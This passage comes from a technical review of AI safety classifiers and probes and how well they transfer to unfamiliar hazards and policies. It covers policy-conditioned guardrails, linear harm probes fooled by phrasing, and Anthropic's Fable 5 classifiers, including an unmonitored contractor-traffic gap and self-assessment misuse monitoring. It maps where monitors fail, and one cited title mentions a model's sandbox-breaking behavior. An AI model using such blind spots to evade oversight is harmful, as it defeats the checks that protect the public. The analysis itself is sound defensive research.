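The method also never trains the model on a forbidden request that becomes acceptable after a policy change. Guideline edits always make a policy stricter, and deletions always leave an unsafe example violating at least one remaining guideline. Liu and colleagues avoided making unsafe prompts acceptable because a prompt may break several rules, and a language model would have to rewrite all of them correctly. But a bank may want to permit discussions that a general policy forbids, such as detailed accounts of how money launderers work. The experiment doesn't show whether augmented training helps in such cases, and the training may do little to reduce overflow.

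Results from medicine are hard to interpret for a related reason. The augmented Llama model caught 99% of the prompts in MedSafetyBench, which tests medical ethics, compared with 68% for the larger Llama Guard 3. But every prompt in that test is unsafe, so it doesn't measure how often a model flags safe prompts, and the untuned Llama model caught 95%.

### Training on many policies

Another approach is to train on many existing policies. In *GSPR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined 19 lists of harms containing 167 policies, including rules on human resources and education from *Poly-Guard*. Each training prompt contained only a sample of the relevant policies, so the model could not rely on a fixed list.

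The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,383 explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score is

format score × (α₁ × correct verdict + α₂ × correct category)

where the format score is 1, 0.5 or 0, each "correct" term is 1 or 0, and the two weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1.

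They tested the models on four datasets with unfamiliar policies, none of them about finance. All the models in this table started from Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Accuracy of the safety verdict | Accuracy of the category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| Fixed policies, reward for the verdict only | 91.8% | 18.5% |
| Varied policies, reward for the verdict only | 93.0% | 72.2% |
| Full GSPR method | 93.1% | 79.9% |

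Training with fixed policies nearly destroyed the model's ability to name the right category, while varying the policies preserved most of it. Both versions used the same training examples, but the prompts in the varied version also asked more explicitly for a category. The result supports Liu and colleagues' explanation that training with a fixed policy teaches the model to ignore its prompt.

However, the benefit over no training is less than half a point for the safety verdict. Even that may overstate how much the method helps catch harm. On the answers in Do-Not-Answer, most of which are safe, GSPR was right 92.3% of the time but had an F1 of only 0.47, slightly below the untuned model's 0.48. GSPR has a clearer advantage in brevity, writing about 78 words per verdict on familiar datasets, compared with the untuned model's 371.

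Adding policies from a single domain seems to help mainly within that domain. When Pham and colleagues added such policies to UniGuard's training data, its score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with similar policies, but the gains on two other benchmarks were much smaller.

Other developers build contrasts between policies into the data. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes Contradictory Example Training, which is meant to make a small model interpret its policy instead of memorizing it. Mistral AI starts with pairs of policies that are easy to confuse and has a language model rewrite harmless text so that it breaks one policy but not the other. Augmented policy training keeps the text and changes the policy instead.

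Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that their model matches or beats much larger guardrails with fixed categories. Mistral AI's published comparison covers only other open guardrails, so it doesn't show whether Shieldstral would do better on an unfamiliar policy than a general-purpose model of the same size, a comparison that most of the guardrails in the financial test failed.

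### Rules with exceptions and unfamiliar terms

Real financial policies contain exceptions and conditions as well as lists of forbidden content. For example, an employee may be allowed to share a confidential document with a regulator only after the legal department approves. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply such policies. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third states similar rules using invented concepts that the policy defines.

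A model had to list every broken rule, usually five to seven, and no others. The percentages below are for exactly correct lists:

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

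This standard is much stricter than a single verdict of safe or unsafe, and newer models may do better. But the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard has trouble with interactions between rules in a long policy. It did far better when the researchers presented one rule at a time, together with the other rules that affected it. Policies of the second kind average about 29 rules, so this method takes about 29 runs per conversation, and someone has to work out in advance which rules affect each other.

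The invented concepts come closest to a hazard that nobody had described when the model was trained. Presenting one rule at a time helped much less with these concepts. On a partial-credit version of the score, GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting beat its lowest by 14.5 points with invented concepts and by 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions, but the setting made little difference with independent rules.

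Zhang and colleagues found that when the rules were independent, models often matched a keyword regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting it, much like the hate-speech classifiers that failed HateCheck. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger an exception and overlooked the context that ruled it out. This mistake can cause a guardrail to miss a real violation, so a developer who adds an exception to a policy needs to test the guardrail on harmful requests that almost qualify for the exception.

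## Whether language models represent different harms in the same way

It would be easy to explain why a classifier trained on one hazard can work on others if the language model's activations already contained a signal for harm in general. Pretraining text describes poisoning, fraud and hacking in similar terms, as things that hurt people and break laws, so a model might develop an internal feature that responds to all of them. A classifier trained only on chemical weapons could learn to use that feature and would then catch cyberattacks too. This would also explain why Martin and Roger's cyber classifier began to flag conversations about chemical harm.

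With such a feature, λ (the lowest combined error in the domain-shift bound) would be small. But training might still produce a classifier that relies partly on chemistry, so transfer between hazards requires both a common feature and training data that lead the classifier to use it.

Researchers usually look for such features with linear probes. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a request scores high if its activations lie far along that direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

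### One direction for 55 kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The training examples for each probe were ten harmful prompts on its topic and ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions.

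The researchers then measured how many directions they needed to describe all 55 probes. They put the weight vectors into one matrix and calculated its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅₅, which show how much each of a set of perpendicular directions contributes. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

In every layer except the second to last, the effective rank was 1, so a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total. If the probes' weight vectors were equally long and every pair equally similar, this would require a cosine of about 0.95 between any two of them, or an angle of about 18 degrees.

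The shared safe examples could produce much of this similarity, so it is weaker evidence for a common harm direction than it looks. Each probe separates one kind of harm from the same safe set, so it roughly follows the line from the centre of the safe examples, S, to the centre of that harm. Suppose two unrelated harms have centres A and B, and that A, B and S are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Then A − S and B − S each have length √2 and their dot product is 1, so their cosine is 0.5. If S were 4.4 times as long as A and B, the cosine would be 0.95. The safe examples might well be that far from all the harmful questions, because they are Alpaca prompts, which come from a different dataset with its own style.

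Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found much lower similarity in a related experiment, reported in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They calculated directions for 11 groups of prompts, most of which a model should decline, such as hate speech, requests for help with crimes and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the directions were calculated using the same pool of harmless prompts, which might be enough to produce cosines near 0.5 even if the groups had nothing else in common. A more informative result is that directions for safety-related refusals were closer to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests, which the shared pool can't explain. However, these directions concern refusal, and a direction for detecting harm may behave differently.

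The words that most strongly triggered Shah and colleagues' probes also cast doubt on whether the probes detected only harm. The ten highest-scoring words for the weapons probe included "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". Nine of the ten also appeared in the list for data theft, which came from a different layer. This overlap may reflect the style of news reports. When the researchers combined all 55 probes and tested them on harmful prompts and mathematics problems from other datasets, accuracy averaged 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The combined probes did better in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

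*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides better evidence for a broad harm signal. The study used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and 100 Alpaca instructions to find one direction in each of 12 small models. The average AUC was 0.982 on evaluation data that included XSTest and two other datasets not used to find the directions. But AdvBench covers many kinds of harm, so the result doesn't show that a direction learned from one hazard works on another.

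A model need not have a single harm direction, because several quite different directions can detect the same harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer summarized the activations for a prompt in two ways, by taking the largest value of each activation over all tokens and by using only the last token. In the same layer, the resulting directions were 73 degrees apart, yet each still ranked harmful requests well when applied to the other kind of summary. A developer's choice of method therefore affects which direction the probe learns.

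### Good ranking with poor recall

A classifier that relies on a partly shared direction can rank harmful requests from a new hazard above most harmless ones and still fail to flag most of them. Suppose, for example, that activations have just three coordinates, one for harm in general, one for chemical harm and one for cyber harm. Harmless requests cluster around (0, 0, 0), harmful chemical requests around (4, 3, 0) and harmful cyber requests around (4, 0, 3). Within each cluster, every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.

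A developer who has only chemical data could use the direction from the harmless centre to the harmful one, scaled to length 1:

w = (4, 3, 0)/5 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

The score of a request x is w·x. The average scores are

- harmless requests: 0
- harmful chemical requests: 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5
- harmful cyber requests: 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.2

The developer sets the threshold at 3.36, which catches 95% of the harmful chemical requests and flags only 0.04% of harmless ones. For two bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same spread, whose averages are d standard deviations apart,

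AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the derivation. For cyber requests, d is 3.2 and the AUC is 0.99, but the probe catches only 44% of them at the old threshold.

The result depends on the cosine between the chemical and cyber directions, which is 0.64 here. If the two hazards remain equally far from harmless requests, other cosines give these figures:

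| Cosine | Average score of harmful cyber requests | AUC on cyber | Recall on cyber at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.75 | above 0.99 | 92% |
| 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 20% |
| 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04% |

AUC falls much more slowly than recall, which depends on a threshold that the developer set for chemical requests.

Lowering the threshold to 1.56 would raise recall on cyber requests to 95%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from 0.04% to 6%. A probe that read only the general coordinate, with a threshold of 2.36, would catch 95% of harmful requests of both kinds and flag only 0.9% of harmless ones. Training on the chemical data favours the mixed direction, however, because it separates harmful chemical requests from harmless ones by 5 units, while the general coordinate alone separates them by only 4. Ordinary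 training can therefore produce a probe that transfers badly even when λ is small and the common feature exists.

A threshold can also fail because all requests on a subject score higher or lower. Suppose every cyber request, harmful or harmless, scores 2 points lower than in the example. The probe still separates harmful from harmless cyber requests just as well, but its recall falls to under 2%. If they all score 2 points higher instead, recall rises to 97% and the probe flags about 9% of harmless cyber requests. A developer with no labelled cyber requests would not know which shift had occurred.

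In the two-feature example from domain-shift theory, recall on the new hazard was zero. When a model represents hazards as vectors, recall can fall by any amount, depending on how much the vectors' directions overlap.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar datasets

Tsatsos found this kind of failure in real probes, though with datasets that each cover several hazards. He trained a probe on each of four models using the 450 prompts in XSTest, then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the probes gave the OR-Bench prompts lower scores. Classifiers tend to score their training examples more confidently than new ones, so part of the drop may come from setting the threshold on XSTest, the training data.

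The probes also have a default threshold of zero, at which a prompt is equally likely to be safe or unsafe according to the probe. This threshold gave a very different balance of errors:

| OR-Bench or Alpaca prompts | Share flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59% to 81% |
| Harmless but alarming | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |

The probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. Some of the false positives may be debatable, since the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process.

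Ranking was also weaker on OR-Bench, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, so a better threshold would only partly solve the problem. On XSTest, the AUCs were 0.88 to 0.93, even though Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt excluded from its training.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found the opposite error. It trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic, one asking for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorized investigation. In the main set of 70 pairs, the five original probes still caught nearly all the harmful requests but also flagged most of the harmless ones. Their AUC fell from above 0.99 on broad data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on these pairs.

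Schwarz also tried other kinds of probe. All the thresholds in this table come from data other than the matched pairs:

| Probes | Harmful requests caught | Harmless counterparts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% |
| Three other types, same training data | 20% to 67% | 0% to 21% |
| Two types trained on requests in 43 categories | 87% to 97% | 13% to 26% |

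The probes in the first two rows were trained on the same data and used the same rule for choosing a threshold, so the method of fitting a probe can determine whether it flags too much or too little. The probes in the last row did best, perhaps because their training data covered 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, though their more elaborate methods may also have helped. On three other sets of pairs, these probes' recall ranged from 56% to 91%.

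In Schwarz's main set, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs. The original probes therefore detected some difference in intent, but scores often differed more between topics than within pairs, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, the average of the miss rate and false-positive rate on the others was 23% to 33%.

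These tests keep broad training data and change the wording or the difficulty of the harmless requests, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the hazard. McKenzie and colleagues also trained their high-stakes probes on many subjects, and those probes likewise ranked outside data well but missed many cases. A probe trained on a single hazard would be less likely to learn the general coordinate, so its threshold may transfer even less well.

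Probes can also perform worse when the underlying model is replaced. Tsatsos applied the same probes to distilled versions of the four models, which were further trained on another model's reasoning. AUC barely changed on XSTest, but the share of harmless but alarming prompts flagged at the default threshold rose to between 38% and 68%. Llorente-Saguer found a larger failure in Gemma 3. A direction from the model before instruction training kept an AUC of 0.92 on the instruction-trained version, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a new direction. A probe that works on a new hazard in one model may therefore need retesting when that model is replaced.

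### Surface patterns and hard negatives

Probes can also learn patterns unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer points out that harmful requests in AdvBench end with a full stop while Alpaca instructions usually don't, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly by punctuation. Llorente-Saguer and Schwarz both removed this punctuation before training their probes.

*False Sense of Security* tested for subtler patterns by using GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests and ordinary instructions flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased those versions, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently relied more on a request's phrasing than on its content. Simple classifiers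 that counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on data like their training data, usually scoring above 95%.

The models may still have a harm feature. The training data paired harmful requests in one style with harmless instructions in another, so style was an easy way to separate them, just as topic was in the two-feature example. When Schwarz trained probes directly on matched pairs, their AUC was at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and at least 0.93 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contained useful information that the broadly trained probes had not used. Some of that information was also in the words, because a word-based classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955.

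On XSTest, by contrast, Tsatsos's probes clearly outperformed a text-only classifier, whose AUC was 0.73. XSTest uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts, which makes word counts much less useful. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, so even training on hard negatives doesn't guarantee that a probe will separate harmful from harmless prompts of other kinds.

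A test can hide the same problem if its harmless prompts are too easy. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes in English and tested them in nine other languages. They used AdvBench and Alpaca for one version of the test and XSTest for the other. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Language | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
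| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Transfer seems nearly perfect in every language with easy negatives, but the Amharic result is close to guessing with hard ones. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed much the same pattern. Poor machine translation may explain some of the loss, particularly in Amharic, but not all of it. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation quality scores, yet the loss was five to ten times larger in Telugu than in the other two.

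The experiment changes the language but keeps the hazards the same. A similar gap could appear with a hazard that is rare in the model's training text, if the model's activations only weakly separate harmful from legitimate requests about it. Testing with easy negatives, such as requests for recipes, would not reveal this, because almost any request about a dangerous subject looks different from them.

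The English score of 0.997 should also be treated with caution because Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation, which can put very similar XSTest prompts into both the training and test sets. Tsatsos kept whole types of prompt out of training and got AUCs of about 0.9 on the same dataset. The two studies also used different models and probes, but the comparison suggests that random splits overstate how well a probe handles prompts unlike those it was trained on.

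### Producing harm and recognizing it

The clearest evidence that different harms share internal machinery concerns how models produce harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights responsible. For each weight W, they calculated

W × ∂L/∂W

where L measures how unlikely the model is to produce a given harmful answer. A negative value means that setting the weight to zero would probably make the answer less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative values to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This affected only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or some 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

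They then removed the weights identified from one kind of harm and tested the model on another. The tests covered malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. To keep the categories separate, they excluded examples that belonged to both. For instance, when testing malware weights on privacy violations, they left out malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights identified from one category substantially reduced harmful output in almost all the others.

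The sets of weights also overlapped, which Orgad and colleagues measured with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was consistently higher for pairs of harm categories than for a harm category paired with trivia questions, where it was close to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the reduction depended on which weights the researchers removed.

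The shared weights also affected harmless subjects. After they were removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. A mechanism common to many harms can apparently extend to legitimate subjects close to them, much as a probe's common direction can.

A safety classifier needs features that recognize harmful requests, and those may be different from the ones that produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues identified separate sets of weights for producing harm, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and answering yes or no when asked whether it is harmful. The Jaccard index between any two sets was below 0.033. They also checked how well models could still recognize harm after losing the weights that produce it:

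| Model | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 99% | 2% |
| After removal | 100% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, original | 99% | 0% |
| After removal | 90% | 8% |

They conclude that recognition remains largely intact. Recall held up well, but the false-positive rate rose sharply in Llama, so the ability to recognize harm is not fully separate from the ability to produce it.

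After the researchers removed the "detection" weights from the Qwen model, it answered "no" when asked whether requests were harmful, for almost every harmful request, yet it could still explain why those requests were harmful nearly as well as before. The weights may therefore control how the model answers a yes-or-no question more than whether it recognizes harm. In Llama, the researchers could not remove detection without damaging the model's other abilities. This may be because recognizing harm depends on general language understanding, in which case a classifier could benefit from what the model learned in pretraining. But the experiments with one harm category at a time tested how models produce harmful output, so they don't show that a model uses the same weights to recognize malware and fraud.

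*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found one direction in a model's activations for recognising harm and another for refusing. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction can make the model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reported a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Llorente-Saguer's directions also worked almost equally well in models whose refusal mechanism other developers had removed, with AUC changing by no more than 0.003.

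A chat model may fail to refuse an unfamiliar hazard even when its activations contain the information a classifier needs, so a probe might still detect the hazard. But that information doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect harm better than the model's own refusals do. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared internal harm monitors with models' own refusals on reworded prompts and found no advantage for the monitors when both raised the same number of false alarms.

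## Claude Fable 5's separate classifiers for separate hazards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with several new classifiers, including one for cybersecurity and one for biology and chemistry. Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers, with fewer safeguards, to vetted organizations as Claude Mythos 5. The design relies very little on classifiers working on hazards they weren't trained on. Anthropic decides which hazards need a classifier and leaves the rest to Claude's safety training and later monitoring.

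### What each classifier covers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four subjects that the new classifiers detect. An older, narrower set of classifiers for chemical and biological weapons still runs alongside them.

| Subject | What the classifier was meant to catch at launch | Anthropic's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | exploiting software flaws and other steps in an attack | cheaper and easier cyberattacks |
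| Biology and chemistry | most requests in either field | help for well-resourced weapons programmes |
| Distillation | large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model | copies released without safeguards |
| Frontier AI development | work such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips | faster progress by developers with weaker safeguards |

When one of these classifiers fires, a less capable Claude model answers in place of Fable, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The AI-development safeguard originally weakened Fable's answers without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected to the secrecy, although Anthropic expected the restriction to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with an ordinary fallback.

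A fallback disrupts the user less than a refusal, so Anthropic can tolerate more false positives. At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January refused 0.05% of production traffic. A session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover far more subjects, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Fable's classifiers clearly intervene much more often.

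Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic widened this coverage because it was no longer certain that it was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

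In domain-shift terms, the labelling rule had changed. A question about viral shells that was safe for a weaker model to answer might not be safe for Mythos 5. Better transfer between hazards would not have helped, because the old classifier was correctly applying a policy that Anthropic no longer considered strict enough.

Separate classifiers also let Anthropic lift one restriction at a time. Approved cyberdefenders received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while the planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. This arrangement depends on each classifier flagging only its own subject, without the overflow that Martin and Roger observed.

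OpenAI divides hazards at an earlier stage, using small classifiers for particular subjects to select what goes to its reasoning model. Google's published research includes probes built specifically for cyberattacks, which suggests that Google also divides hazards to some extent.

Outsiders can't tell from test results whether a company uses one classifier for several hazards or a separate one for each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rate was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. Either design could produce such similar rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% on chemical weapons.

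### Four categories of cyber request

Many cybersecurity tasks are dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders both need them. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding an attack from security software | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorized attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | block until Anthropic can identify legitimate users |
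| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware, studying for a certificate | allow, with some accidental blocks |

The prohibited activities are much more useful to attackers than to defenders, although defenders regularly use some of them. High-risk dual-use activities are often either crimes or routine work depending on whether the system's owner has agreed to them. A request rarely proves that the owner has agreed, and LEG had a similar difficulty with copyright.

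The high-risk list also includes finding flaws that other widely available models would not easily find, which Anthropic wants to block Fable from doing. As other companies release better models, the same request about the same code can move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. The classifier would then need new labels for old examples.

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifier block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so fewer harmful requests do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger than in any previous launch. Most low-risk dual-use requests that Fable blocks fall within the margin, along with some benign ones.

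Widening the margin has an effect similar to lowering a classifier's threshold. A wide margin may therefore catch a new kind of cyberattack that only partly resembles the training examples. It would probably do little for a hazard that doesn't resemble a cyberattack at all. For instance, a request for a romance scam might score so low on the cyber classifier that even a very wide margin wouldn't catch it.

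### Harms that the cyber classifier leaves out

Anthropic lists several activities that overlap with cybersecurity but are outside the cyber classifiers' scope. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and the others are not considered harmful. Anthropic doesn't say which activities belong to which group, so the last column below is inferred from how serious each activity is.

| Excluded activity | Similar activity that the cyber classifiers cover | Probable treatment |
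|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams, including social engineering without malware | phishing that delivers malware | another classifier |
| General financial or cryptocurrency crime, including stealing from wallets | malware that steals data | another classifier |
| Modifying games or cheating in them | writing exploits for software | allowed |
| Solving CAPTCHAs, collecting data from websites, evading bot detection, automating purchases | getting around a login | mostly allowed |

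Which classifier covers a fraudulent email can therefore depend on whether it carries malware. An email that tricks someone into revealing a password is harder to place, because stealing credentials is on the high-risk cyber list, but social engineering without malware or another cyber element is on the excluded list. If the cyber and fraud classifiers are each trained to exclude such requests on the assumption that the other covers them, neither will flag them. Developers who divide hazards this way need test cases near the boundaries as well as typical examples of each hazard.

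The boundary also affects how to read research results. Martin and Roger's cyber classifier was meant to flag romance scams, while Anthropic's deployed one is meant to allow them. If the deployed classifier had low recall on scams, that would reflect the scope Anthropic chose and would not show whether the classifier can transfer.

### The cost of wide safety margins

Anthropic has changed the margins several times since launch:

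| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July | new cyber classifier when Fable 5 returned after a suspension | more false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| August | new biology constitution and retrained classifier | about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September (Fable 5.1) | more precise cyber safeguards, and permission to look for software flaws | about 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
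| November (Fable 5.2) | further reduction in blocking | about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The biology margin was the widest. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This hurt users with everyday health questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests stopped some sessions mid-task and that the excessive blocking became a running joke.

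To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the model. Users could then ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and healthcare professionals got more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and requests in those areas went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable was still unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

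Some of these reductions come from a change in policy rather than corrected mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the September change as 60% fewer false positives, but attributes part of the fall to allowing users to search for software flaws. Requests that were deliberately blocked under the old policy no longer count as blocks. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still led to a fallback.

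Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early testing of Fable 5.2 on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, an overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic directs organizations that need more to its verification programmes, which give access to Mythos.

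Together, the August and November reductions give a rough idea of how wide the first biology margin was. Of every 100 fallbacks at launch, about 15 would remain after August's 85% cut and about 9 after November's further 40% cut. The tests covered different periods and perhaps different mixtures of users, so the true figure could be quite different from 9. Still, most of the biology requests that triggered fallbacks in June were apparently ones that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer by November.

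The benefit of the wide margin is much harder to judge. Anthropic says that the narrower biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. But it reports these reductions without recall figures, so outsiders can see how many harmless requests the wide margin blocked but not how many harmful ones it caught that a narrow margin would have missed.

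False positives can also distort measurements of the model itself. On one computer-use benchmark, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a score of zero on every task where a safeguard intervened.

### Contractor traffic that no classifier checked

Even an excellent classifier can't catch harmful content in traffic it doesn't check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

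The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated threat actors Anthropic plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

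| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Other contractor work | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 of the red-teaming ones, chosen at random. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the search depended on another classifier, Sonnet 5, and staff would not have seen any harmful conversation it failed to flag.

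Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that similar gaps are more likely to exist than it had thought. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its February risk report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

The classifiers had been trained on biological weapons, the same hazard they failed to screen for, so this failure had nothing to do with transfer between hazards. Testing the classifiers by themselves could not have revealed the problem, no matter how many hazards the test covered. Someone would have had to send a harmful test request through the contractors' platform and check whether it was blocked and logged.

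### Misuse found by self-assessment

Anthropic found other gaps by having Claude review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

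The review takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. The extra computation is less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

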